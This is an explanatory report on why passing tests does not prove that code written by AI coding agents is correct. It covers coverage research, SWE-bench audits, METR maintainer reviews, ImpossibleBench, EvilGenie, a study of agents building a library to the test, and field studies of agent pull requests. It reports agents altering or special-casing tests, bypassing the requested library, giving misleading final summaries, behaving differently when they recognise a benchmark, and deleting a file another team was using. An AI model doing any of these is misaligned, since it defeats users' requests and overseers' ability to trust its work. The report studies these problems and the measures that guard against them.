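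Harder tasks do not necessarily have stronger tests. SWE-bench Pro tasks need larger edits, and the best agent in the *SWE-ABS* study solved only 45.9% of them. On a sample of 150 of these tasks, generated tests lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a separate review of SWE-bench Pro, reports that thin tests were the main problem in only 4.1% of tasks according to agents supervised by a researcher, and in 9.4% according to human engineers. These figures are low partly because the review gave each faulty task one main label, more often for overly strict tests than for thin ones. The review also closely examined only the tasks that an automatic filter had flagged.

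Rates can be much lower when the tests are written to catch wrong solutions. Programming contest organizers write such tests because contestants submit many programs that almost work. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) took 216 repaired programs that had passed contest tests and ran them against the full hidden tests of LeetCode, a programming practice site. Only 4 (1.85%) failed. Contest problems are short and have exact specifications, so this rate would be hard to match in an ordinary project.

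### Running code is not the same as checking it

Measuring *f* requires a set of changes known to be wrong, so teams often rely on coverage instead, which a tool can record automatically. But a test detects a fault only if it runs the faulty code on an input that triggers the fault and checks a result that the fault has altered. Coverage shows only that the code ran, as the faulty comparison did in both tests of the shop's delivery function.

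Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tried to settle a disagreement among earlier studies, some of which had ignored the number of tests in a suite. According to the software research blog It Will Never Work in Theory (2021), they found that suites with higher coverage detected more faults, with a moderate to high correlation, but also tended to contain more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was only low to moderate. So a team that adds tests will probably catch more faults and see its coverage rise, but it can't conclude that the higher coverage caused the improvement.

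*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), from the same conference, is more favourable to coverage. It notes that developers seldom compare several suites for one program and usually want to know whether the one they have is good. Across suites from many open-source projects, it found that the share of statements a suite runs predicted how many planted faults it would detect, and did so better than more complex kinds of coverage.

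The two results are compatible. Coverage reflects how much testing a project has had, which varies greatly between projects. It is less useful for choosing between two suites of similar size for the same program, or for deciding whether a suite with 90% coverage would catch a particular mistake. Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020) proposed a more direct method, which estimates how likely a suite is to detect a given fault if the suite meets a set of goals, such as running every line.

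The audits of SWE-bench also suggest that coverage is only part of the problem. *SWE-ABS* added its tests in stages. The first generated tests exposed at least one wrong patch in each of 190 tasks. Tests for lines that had not yet run raised this to 198 tasks, and tests aimed at specific wrong versions of the fix raised it to 251. Running the remaining lines exposed few additional mistakes, although the order of the stages may matter, because the first tests had probably already covered much of the code.

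Li and colleagues looked at why the wrong versions had passed in a sample of 77 tasks. In 43, the tests tried too few inputs, and in 15 they skipped part of the code that the fix had changed. In 13 others, the assertions were weak. One test turned a list of pages into plain data before checking it, so it couldn't detect that the pages had the wrong type. In the remaining 6, the tests ran in a clean environment and missed faults that depend on existing settings.

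Even a fail-to-pass test, which fails before the developers' fix and passes after it, may accept wrong patches or reject correct ones. Wu and colleagues describe SWEPatchTest, a benchmark that runs generated tests on many patches for the same bug. The best system produced fail-to-pass tests in 59% of tasks. In only 9% of tasks did its tests also accept every sampled patch labelled correct and reject every one labelled wrong. This standard is demanding, since one misclassified patch is enough to fail it. The labels also come from the original benchmarks' tests, which are themselves imperfect.

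Low coverage is still a useful warning, because a fault in a line that no test runs cannot make a test fail. In the 211 tasks for which Li and colleagues added tests, the developers' tests had run an average of only 41% of the lines in and around the fix. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend using coverage to find under-tested code, but not as a target. A coverage target is particularly risky for an agent that writes its own tests, because the agent can raise coverage by calling a function without knowing what it should return.

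### What functional tests leave out

A change can do what the request asked and still be unfit to merge. A project may also require documentation, tests for each new feature, and code that reuses existing functions. The tests that grade agents on benchmarks check almost none of this.

In August 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared test results with manual review. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects with strict standards and passed the developers' hidden tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches, including 4 that had passed the tests, and found that none could be merged without changes.

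| Problem found in review | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or inadequate | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

The tests helped show whether the core function worked, but the other problems were about as common in patches that passed as in patches that failed, so *s*/*f* for documentation was close to 1. Four passing patches are too few for precise rates, and the reviewers didn't maintain the projects. The reviewers estimated that the passing patches needed another 26 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on a whole task. By that estimate, the agent had done much of the work, though none of the passing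 patches was ready to merge.

The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used more patches and better-qualified reviewers. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original human-written fixes, which the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them.

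Reviewers therefore reject some good work, and METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score would be 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores still averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, and about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

Besides rejecting patches for style, the maintainers rejected some that did not fix the reported problem or that broke other code. Those patches had passed the tests despite being incorrect. METR found that the Claude models improved mainly in code quality between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that GPT-5's code quality was considerably worse than theirs.

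The gap probably overstates how much of the agents' work was unusable. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after a review. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. Newer models may do better. However, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which favored the agents. A test score still can't show how many patches a maintainer would accept, because the tests don't check everything that matters to the maintainer.

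Both comparisons judge one patch at a time. *Test Coverage Won't Save You*, a blog post by the software company Forestwalk, is about what happens to a project after many patches that each look fine on their own. It responds to Garry Tan's proposal that the main way to keep agents on track is to require 90% coverage for every change. Forestwalk argues that tests preserve what the code does but not how developers have organised it. If a project has three slightly different functions for fetching data, all three can pass their tests, and the next agent can't tell which one to follow, so it may extend one of them or write a fourth.

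Forestwalk also argues that high coverage can make such a project harder to clean up, because every redundant function comes with tests that protect it. This depends on what the tests check. If someone merged two functions that calculate the delivery charge, a test of the charge at checkout would still pass and help confirm that the charge hadn't changed. A test that calls one of the two functions by name would fail if the merge removed that function. Agents that write a test for every function they add will produce many tests of the second kind.

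The post draws on the company's experience and gives no measurements, but part of it is consistent with the experiments on structural decay, in which agents reused less of their own code as a program grew. Those experiments showed higher costs more clearly than more failures, so declining coherence may raise costs well before it makes any test fail.

Automatic checks can enforce some of these standards. Forestwalk has one that fails if a change adds more than 5 kilobytes to the code that users' browsers download, and another that stops certain parts of the program from calling its AI services. Such checks work only for precise rules. It is harder to define when a new function is too similar to an existing one, so Forestwalk uses a language model to compare each change with the rest of the code. The company says this review misses some problems and raises false alarms, and that people still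 have to make the final judgement.

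## What happens when passing the tests becomes the goal?

Most of the wrong changes described so far passed their tests by accident. An agent can also make passing the tests its goal, and may then pass them without doing what the user asked. Agents from 2025 often did this when a test contradicted the request, even though their instructions forbade it. They rarely did it when the tests were fair, and some newer models do it much less. In a small experiment from 2026, agents passed nearly every test without tampering with any, yet often left out or never used parts of the library they had been asked to build.

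### Altering tests, special-casing them, or missing the request

Suppose the shop's owner wants a delivery function that the website's checkout page and a phone app can both call. The tests open the checkout page and check the charge for orders of 20, 50 and 80. An agent could alter the tests, for example by replacing the expected charges with whatever the page shows. It could special-case the tests with code that recognises those three totals and returns the right charge for each. Or it could write the correct rule directly into the checkout page without creating a function that the app can call.

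The owner can catch an altered test by comparing the test file with the original, and special-casing by trying an order of 35. Neither check helps when the rule is correct but in the wrong place. The page charges the right amount for every order, so more tests of the page would pass too.

Incorrect changes also pass a test suite more often when an agent aims to pass the tests than when it makes ordinary mistakes, because the agent chooses changes that are likely to pass.

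### Tests that no correct program can pass

Counting how often agents alter or special-case tests in ordinary work is slow, because someone has to read every passing change. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by making the tests contradict the request. An agent that follows the request fails the tests, so any agent that passes them has violated the request.

The researchers used 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. A language model altered the tests for each task in two ways. One version changes a single expected value, as if someone had replaced `shipping(50) == 0` with `shipping(50) == 5`. The other keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it, so no ordinary function can pass both. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers kept an alteration only if both the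 developers' fix and the unchanged code failed the altered tests.

Agents could read and edit the tests, and they received feedback after each failed submission. They were told to put the request first, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered test value. On the tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and OpenAI's o3 49%, while all the models tested averaged 38%. Violations were much rarer on the contest problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of those with one altered test value.

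More capable models generally had higher violation rates, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 had lower rates than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. The methods also varied by model. On the contradictory SWE-bench tests, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder altered the tests in more than 79% of their violations. OpenAI models such as GPT-5 and o3 also special-cased the tests, changed how the program compares values, or made it return different results for the same input on different calls.

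These rates don't show how often the agents would do this in ordinary work, where few tests contradict the request. Some violations may have been misunderstandings. In one task, the agent had to stop Django's database code from using outdated names for two settings, but the altered test expected an outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 gave the outdated name priority and said this kept the program compatible with older code. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had made up an excuse or misread the task.

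But agents face similar conflicts in real code. In BOBA-Bench, for example, two outdated tests led Claude Fable 5 to put back a colon.

### Instructions, access and a way to stop

Zhong and colleagues also tested ways to reduce violations. Changing the wording of the instructions and letting the agent hand the task to a person had some of the largest effects.

| Change | Tasks with contradictory tests | Model | Violations before | Violations after |
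|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Contest problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to flag the task for a person | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to flag the task for a person | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The loosest instructions told the agent to follow the specification, pass all the tests, and not modify them. When the instructions left out the demand to pass the tests, GPT-5 and o3 still had violation rates above 85% on the contest problems. The strictest version told the agent to stop if a test contradicted the specification, explain the contradiction, and not shape the code to fit the test. This version reduced violations much less on SWE-bench, where the agent works in a large project with many files, than on the contest problems. On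 the unaltered contest problems, the wording made no statistically significant difference to the models' scores.

The option to flag a task may have worked so well because it let an agent end the task by reporting the error. Without the option, an agent that stopped and explained the contradiction still received a failure message and had to continue. Adding the option lowered scores on unaltered tasks only slightly. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

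When agents could submit several times and see failure messages between attempts, rather than submit only once, their average score on unaltered SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, but violations on the contradictory tasks also rose, from 33% to 38%.

Hiding the tests cut violations to almost zero, but agents also solved fewer of the unaltered tasks, probably because they could no longer learn names and conventions from the tests.

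Making the tests read-only stopped agents from altering them and restored the scores on unaltered tasks. It was most effective for Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly relied on altering tests. It did not stop special-casing, because an agent can still read the expected values and write code that returns them. Read-only tests therefore can't guarantee that the code solves the general problem.

### What held-out tests miss

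A project can keep some tests visible for guidance and hold back others to catch special-casing. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) tried this in *EvilGenie* on 154 hard contest problems. They held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and gave each agent a folder where it could edit everything, including the visible tests. The agents were Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

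On the 145 problems with fair tests, the three agents special-cased the tests in only 4 of 435 attempts. On the other nine problems, which had faulty tests, such as ones that accepted only one of several correct answers, they did so in 9 of 27 attempts. The contrast may be slightly inflated, because the researchers identified two of the nine problems while reviewing the agents' attempts. Still, the result matches ImpossibleBench's finding that agents are far more likely to work around a test when an honest solution can't pass it.

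The held-out tests flagged some good-faith solutions and missed some bad ones. Nine solutions to the fair problems passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. Human reviewers found that four of the nine were genuine attempts that each failed just one held-out test, for instance because the program was too slow or overlooked a rare case. Three of Claude Code's solutions passed all the visible and held-out tests with a shortcut that did not solve the general problem. The held-out tests came from the same collection as the visible ones, so they had similar gaps.

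A project can also ask another model to look for cheating. On the fair problems, GPT-5 caught every case that Gabor and colleagues had confirmed and raised one false alarm. But there were only a dozen confirmed cases in total, and people checked only a sample of the unflagged solutions. In ImpossibleBench, model reviewers caught 86% to 89% of violations on contest problems. On SWE-bench, Claude Sonnet 4 caught only 42% to 50%, and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. Opus 4 accepted the change to Django's database settings, for example, because the explanation about older code sounded reasonable.

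### Newer models

Anthropic has since run its own tests with impossible coding tasks, with and without an instruction not to cheat. Figures for three models from the first half of 2026 appear in an article by All Things How and in *Reward Hacking*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Violations by default | Violations with an instruction not to cheat |
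|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

The newer models did not behave much better by default, but they followed the instruction more reliably. All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a small set of tasks, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The tasks also differ from those in ImpossibleBench, so the table can't show how much models have improved since 2025.

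By late 2026, agents from different companies varied widely in how often they exploited flaws in how a task measures success. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests for this in 25 scenarios, with five repetitions of each variant, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra exploited such flaws 0.8% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 both did so 4.1% of the time, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Not all the scenarios involve software tests. In one, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using.

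Other tasks give quite different rates for the same models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time on a benchmark still in development, and Fable 5.2 about 10%. In one environment with a deliberate loophole, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

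peralice describes these results as very tentative. If they hold up, a low rate in a safety test could partly reflect a model recognising the test, and the rate in everyday programming might be higher. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the company now tests its models on impossible tasks and on scenarios based on real incidents, but acknowledges that this testing still has limits.

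### A perfect score without the library

Agents can also pass every test without altering or special-casing any of them, and still not deliver what the user wanted. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) studied this at Microsoft with GitHub's coding agent, Copilot CLI, running on Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The agent had to rebuild an interactive data table, written for the web framework React, as a reusable library for Angular, another web framework. The original table was the specification, so the agent could settle any question about the intended behaviour by reading its code or running it.

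A suite of 222 tests operated the new table in a browser and checked that it behaved like the original. The original passed all of them, so none of them required incorrect behavior. But a component library has no page for a browser to open, so the tests needed a demo page that displayed the table. The instructions were to build the table as reusable components, "not as monolithic demos".

In some runs the agent had no access to the suite. In others, it could run the tests and see their names and results, but not their code. Half of the runs with access included a warning to treat the suite as an aid, not the goal. Each model did three runs in each condition, for a total of 18.

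Ma and colleagues then examined four parts of the table: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. For each part, they checked whether the library contained working code and whether the demo used it.

| Model | Access to the suite | Tests passed, of 222 | Parts missing from the library or unused, of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, with warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
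| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, without warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes, with warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes, without warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without the suite, agents built real libraries that lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours. They wrote their own tests, but these didn't exercise the table in a browser as a user would. With the suite, scores were almost perfect, except in one GPT-5.5 run where the agent never ran the tests and scored 161. In 7 of the 11 runs where the agent did use the suite, the demo handled at least one of the four parts itself. In 12 cases, the library had code for the part but the demo never called it, and in 8 the library had no working code for the part.

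To confirm that the unused code really was unused, the researchers replaced the library function for one part at a time with an empty one, changing nothing else, and reran that part's tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code disabled, so the demo must have been doing the resizing. In a Claude run with the same perfect score, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail, because that demo relied on the library. Overall, the tests still passed for all 12 unused parts, while disabling the three used parts tested for comparison caused failures.

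This check involves deliberately adding a fault, as when calculating a mutation score, but the fault goes in the code the user asked for. If no test fails with the fault in place, the passing suite is no evidence that this code works.

The agents' final messages did not reveal the problem. At the end of one run, GPT-5.5 reported that it had built reusable components with sorting, selection and resizing, but the whole program was a single 1,758-line file with no separate library. In another run, GPT-5.5 wrote while planning that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". This suggests it was working towards the tests, although it may also have failed to see the difference between the demo and the library.

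Even when the library worked, access to the suite seems to have changed what the agents treated as necessary. Each of the three Claude runs without access included the file needed to publish the library and 10 or 11 test files, while none of the six Claude runs with access included the publishing file or any test files. METR's reviewers found similar gaps in patches that had passed their tests.

The experiment used one task, one agent product and three runs per condition, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. It also can't establish whether the warning helped Claude, which had unused or missing parts in two of three runs without the warning and in none of the three runs with it. The comparison with the runs that had no access is also imperfect. Agents in those runs left no demo for the tests to use, so the researchers wrote one for each library and made it call the library.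 One of those libraries also lacked code for keyboard navigation, although the table counts no parts as missing. The comparison is therefore more reliable for test scores than for how often a demo bypasses its library.

### When tests decide what a model learns

Tests also influence models during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. For coding tasks, the reward usually depends on passing the tests. Suppose a model attempts a hard task 100 times. Four attempts solve it, six special-case the tests, and the rest fail. If the suite accepts all ten, 60% of the rewarded attempts special-case the tests, so training makes special-casing more likely too. If the suite rejects those six, only the real solutions are rewarded. As with retries, weak tests do the most harm on hard tasks.

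Developers also collect attempts that passed and train another model to imitate them. Any wrong change that passed then becomes an example to copy.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often tests accept such changes. A model tried to write changes that passed the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the problems. Rajan then ran each passing change alongside the developers' fix and counted the task as exploitable if the two behaved differently on at least one input. Claude Sonnet 4 found such a change for 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for an average of 57.8% over three runs. A test suite that was adequate for one generation of models may therefore be too weak for the next.

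The 57.8% probably overstates the rate for a model in training, because the attacking model could see part of the developers' fix. When it couldn't, the rate fell to 32.0%. Some of the remaining differences may also be harmless, and the rate falls further, to 10.2%, if only differences on inputs mentioned in the bug report are counted.

Comparing the exploits with the developers' fix also showed that when Sonnet 5.5 could not see the fix, 31% of its passing "exploits" were the same fix. Repairing a small bug may be the easiest way to pass the tests.

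Deliberate attacks show what the tests allow, but not what agents do when they are trying to solve the task. To study the latter, Rajan examined attempts from the training data of an open coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. The model's developers had kept these attempts because their changes passed the tests. Of 873 changes that were not identical to the reference fix, 169 (19.4%) gave a different result from it in a situation that the request described. A model reviewed those 169 and judged 60 wrong, or 6.9% of the 873. The rate ranges from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on how its verdicts are combined with a second model's, and no person checked the verdicts.

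Some of these changes were clear examples of special-casing. One checked for the random numbers that the tests used and looked up the answers in a table. Another left security checks out of a service that issues login tokens, and the tests did not detect the omission.

Two other training sets had lower rates of wrong changes, 5.4% of 485 and 2.3% of 384. In the second set, seven of the nine wrong changes were incomplete fixes or broke something else. The other two came from tasks whose tests checked only unrelated work, so an agent could ignore the request and still earn the full reward. A model trained on these examples would more likely learn that a partial fix is good enough than learn special-casing.

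It is less clear how much this affects the trained model, and Rajan makes no claim about it. Rajan cites Zhang's *When the reward suite is leaky* (2026), which compared training with and without naturally occurring false passes on short Python exercises and found a difference of only 0.20 percentage points on new problems. But Rajan also cites *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which reports better results after strengthening the tests used in training. The results may differ partly because short exercises leave less room for partial or misplaced work than changes to a large project.

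The effects may also extend beyond coding. InternetUA reports that, in research Anthropic published in August 2026, models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), which Rajan cites, had a similar result. However, those experiments concern models that had learned to cheat, and most of the wrong changes in the training set with the lowest rate look more like unfinished work than cheating.

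## What has happened in real projects?

Benchmarks use hidden tests to reveal failures, but in a working project a defect usually goes uncounted until someone notices it. Studies of public projects find that agents' accepted work needs bug fixes about 1.5 times as often as people's, although the difference is only a little over one percentage point. It is unclear whether adding tests to a change makes such fixes less likely. With strong checks in place, agents have also built a C compiler, an HTML parser and a small operating system, but people mostly publish such projects when they succeed.

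### How often agents' changes need fixing

A pull request is a proposed change to a project, which its maintainers can accept (merge) or reject. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by five coding agents in popular open-source projects. For each one, they looked for a later pull request that counted as a fix, edited at least one of the same files, and was merged within 30 days. They then used a language model to classify whether the later pull request repaired the earlier change or only touched the same code. In a sample that a researcher checked, 90% of those classified as repairs did repair the earlier change.

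The researchers compared agents with human developers on a smaller set of pull requests, because they needed changes by both from the same period. Of 2,012 agent pull requests, 3.68% needed a fix, compared with 2.34% of 4,063 human ones. Within the same project, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests, with an interval of 1.10 to 2.39. In the full set, about 70% of the fixes to agents' changes came from the same agent that made the change.

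Comparing changes within a project removes differences between projects, but not between tasks. Developers may give agents different work from what they do themselves, and may review it differently. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 61% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review, so some of the extra fixes may reflect missing review rather than worse code. An agent can also open a separate pull request for a small repair that a developer might include in other work, where the study would not count it. The data end in mid-2025, and neither rate includes defects that nobody noticed within a month.

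A longer study, *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026), tracked new lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026 and recorded when and why someone changed or removed each one. Overall, agents' lines were not significantly more likely to change than people's. But bug fixes changed agents' lines at 1.51 times the rate of people's, with an interval of 1.06 to 2.16. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

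Xia and Miller also found that projects spent more effort on corrections as agents' share of the code grew. A share 10 percentage points higher went with about 8% higher odds that a saved change in the following month was a correction. The increase was similar when they counted only changes by people, so the extra corrections weren't all made by agents.

Their comparison adjusts for project and file type, but again not for task difficulty. Some of the code counted as human-written probably came from AI tools that left no trace, which would make the real difference larger than the measured one.

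### More code, and more complex code

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compares 806 projects before and after they adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. It matches them with 1,380 similar projects that had not adopted Cursor. The difference between the two groups' changes over time estimates Cursor's effect, provided that both groups would have changed in the same way without it.

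In the first month, the adopting projects added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but this gain disappeared after two months. Static analysis warnings rose by 30% and a measure of how hard the code is to understand rose by 42%, and both increases lasted.

He et al. attribute much of the rise in warnings to projects having more code. When they modelled how a project's size, pace and quality affect one another, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but still raised complexity by about 9%. Neither warnings nor complexity is a direct measure of failures, and in SWE-Maintain, the complexity of an agent's earlier changes did not reliably predict whether it would fail the next task.

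The study also can't show how much anyone used Cursor. It dates adoption from the first Cursor settings file in a project, which a single developer could have added. Some of the matched projects probably used other AI tools, so the estimates compare Cursor with ordinary practice at the time, not with programming without AI. Teams that adopted Cursor may have differed from other teams in ways the matching missed.

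*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) applied similar methods to agents that work more independently. Warnings rose by 17.7% in projects where such an agent was the first AI tool. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) then divided those projects by whether the team had saved files of instructions for AI tools, such as coding standards, alongside the code. Complexity rose by 53% in projects without these files and by 27% in projects with them.

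Denisov-Blanch and colleagues treat the idea that a few pages of instructions halve the damage as a hypothesis to test, because only 3.8% of the projects with instructions had added them before the month in which they adopted the agent. Teams that write instructions may also test and review more carefully, or use better models.

### Do changes with tests turn out better?

Agent pull requests with tests are not merged more often than those without, which suggests that tests don't help maintainers trust a change. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects merged 62% of the agent pull requests that changed both code and tests, and 77% of those that changed only code. Size may explain the gap, since *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) reports that pull requests with tests were larger and took longer to complete. In that paper's data, however,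 projects merged pull requests with and without tests at similar rates.

Whether a project accepts an agent's change seems to depend more on the maintainers' habits than on whether the change touches a test. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), Qi, Li and colleagues collected 1,262 agent changes meant to make software faster. Projects accepted 55% of those that changed a test and 58% of those that didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. But projects that had merged at most 40% of agents' earlier pull requests accepted 33% of these changes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%.

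Many projects automatically run their tests and other checks on every pull request. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of an agent's pull request being merged.

Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged changes that had included a test change, to check whether they worked. Eighteen delivered a real improvement, three delivered less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. The tests rarely distinguished these outcomes. In 17 of the 28 cases where the tests could run on the old code, they passed there too. One test allowed 100 milliseconds for an operation that had taken about 0.04 milliseconds before the agent changed it.

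Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did in ways their descriptions didn't mention. In ten of these, the new code failed or gave a different result on inputs the function was supposed to handle. For instance, a faster search in a Java library could no longer find entries added in descending order. A limit on how often clients could contact a server stopped working properly once more than 1,024 clients were active. None of the tests in the pull requests covered these inputs, although the tests typically ran about 89% of the changed lines that affected speed. The researchers chose small changes they could rerun easily, so these counts are not rates for agents' work in general.

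Xia and Miller came closer to asking whether well-tested projects have less trouble with agents' code. They expected agents' code to be reworked less, relative to people's, in projects where test files made up a larger share of the changes, but they found no significant link. In their discussion, they describe the result as leaning in the expected direction, but the estimate in their table leans the other way. Their measure of testing is also crude, because it counts edits to test files rather than the faults those tests can detect.

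Review was more clearly associated with the relative burden of reworking agents' code. That burden was about 6% higher for every additional 10 percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review. Even so, the six project characteristics that Xia and Miller examined explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

Agents also change test suites differently from people. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compares 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects. Within the same project, pull requests with agent involvement had about 1.5 times the odds of adding tests, but lower odds of modifying or deleting existing ones. Agents may be leaving trusted tests alone, as they should, or they may be adding new tests without updating or removing outdated ones. Studies of agent-written test files have found that many of these tests check very little, so adding them doesn't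 necessarily strengthen the suite.

None of these studies can isolate the effect of tests, because none assigned tests to changes at random. Developers may ask for tests mainly when a change is risky, which would make tests look harmful. Careful teams may also write more tests and review more closely, which would make tests look helpful. BOBA-Bench avoided this problem by running the same requests both with the earlier tests visible and with them hidden, but no one has done the same in real projects.

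### A suite that missed what users cared about

Qwen Code is a command-line coding agent that, like Codex, consists of a language model and a wrapper program. Users of such agents often report that an update has made the agent worse, and they usually blame the model. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) checked whether the wrapper could be responsible. They ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with the same model on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each.

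The releases solved 30.5% of the tasks on average, with no significant trend over time. But the model processed about 391,000 tokens (word fragments) per task in the first nine releases and nearly 668,000 in the latest ones. Since providers often charge by the token, users could pay about 70% more for the same number of solved tasks.

Some of the increases were sudden. Version 0.1.5 came out one day after version 0.1.4 and solved the same 26% of tasks, but used 52% more tokens. Its developers had rewritten the tools that search a project and changed how the tools' output reached the model. Version 0.3.0 used 131% more tokens than the release before it, but solved 33% of tasks instead of 26%. At version 0.5.0, the share of solved tasks fell from 39.4% to 32.5% after a change to the code that translates the model's requests for tools.

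All of these changes passed the project's automated checks. Qwen Code had more than 300 tests, which checked whether the program's functions worked. None measured how many of a sample of coding tasks the agent solved, and none failed when it used too many tokens. So a rewritten search tool could return the right files and pass its tests while the agent as a whole became more expensive to use. Agents like this often update themselves or prompt users to upgrade, so the new versions reached people quickly.

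The evidence is stronger for the rise in token use than for the loss of ability. With only 50 tasks and two runs per release, a drop of seven points at one of 34 updates might be chance. The rise in token use is much larger, and the two runs of each release gave similar results. The study also covers only one agent and one model, and another model might be less affected by the same changes to the wrapper.

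The missing test would also have been harder to write than `shipping(50) == 0`. A single run of an agent can fail by chance, so a useful check has to run many tasks and compare the average with an earlier release. Ben Sghaier and colleagues suggest that the developers probably omitted such a check because it would cost too much to run after every change. Running it only before each release would still have caught the 52% increase before users did.

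### Building to an existing standard

Some developers have given agents much larger jobs in areas where the results are unusually easy to check. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini described on Anthropic's engineering blog how a team of 16 Claude agents wrote a C compiler, a program that turns code in the language C into instructions for a processor. According to *TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026), the project took nearly 2,000 sessions and about $20,000, and produced 100,000 lines of code in the language Rust. The compiler can build version 6.9 of Linux for three types of processor.

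Linux is a demanding test for a compiler because it is a huge program that the agents did not write and could not simplify to suit their compiler. But a successful build does not test the agents' compiler on the parts of the job that other tools do. The compiler had no assembler or linker, the tools that turn its output into a finished program, so it used those of GCC, an established compiler. It also relied on GCC for the 16-bit code that Linux needs on some processors.

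Emil Stenström used coding agents in 2025 to build JustHTML, an HTML parser written in Python. It reads the text of a web page and works out the page's structure. According to Monperrus, it passes all 9,200 tests in html5lib-tests, a public conformance suite for HTML parsers. Stenström says the complete suite let the agent measure its own progress.

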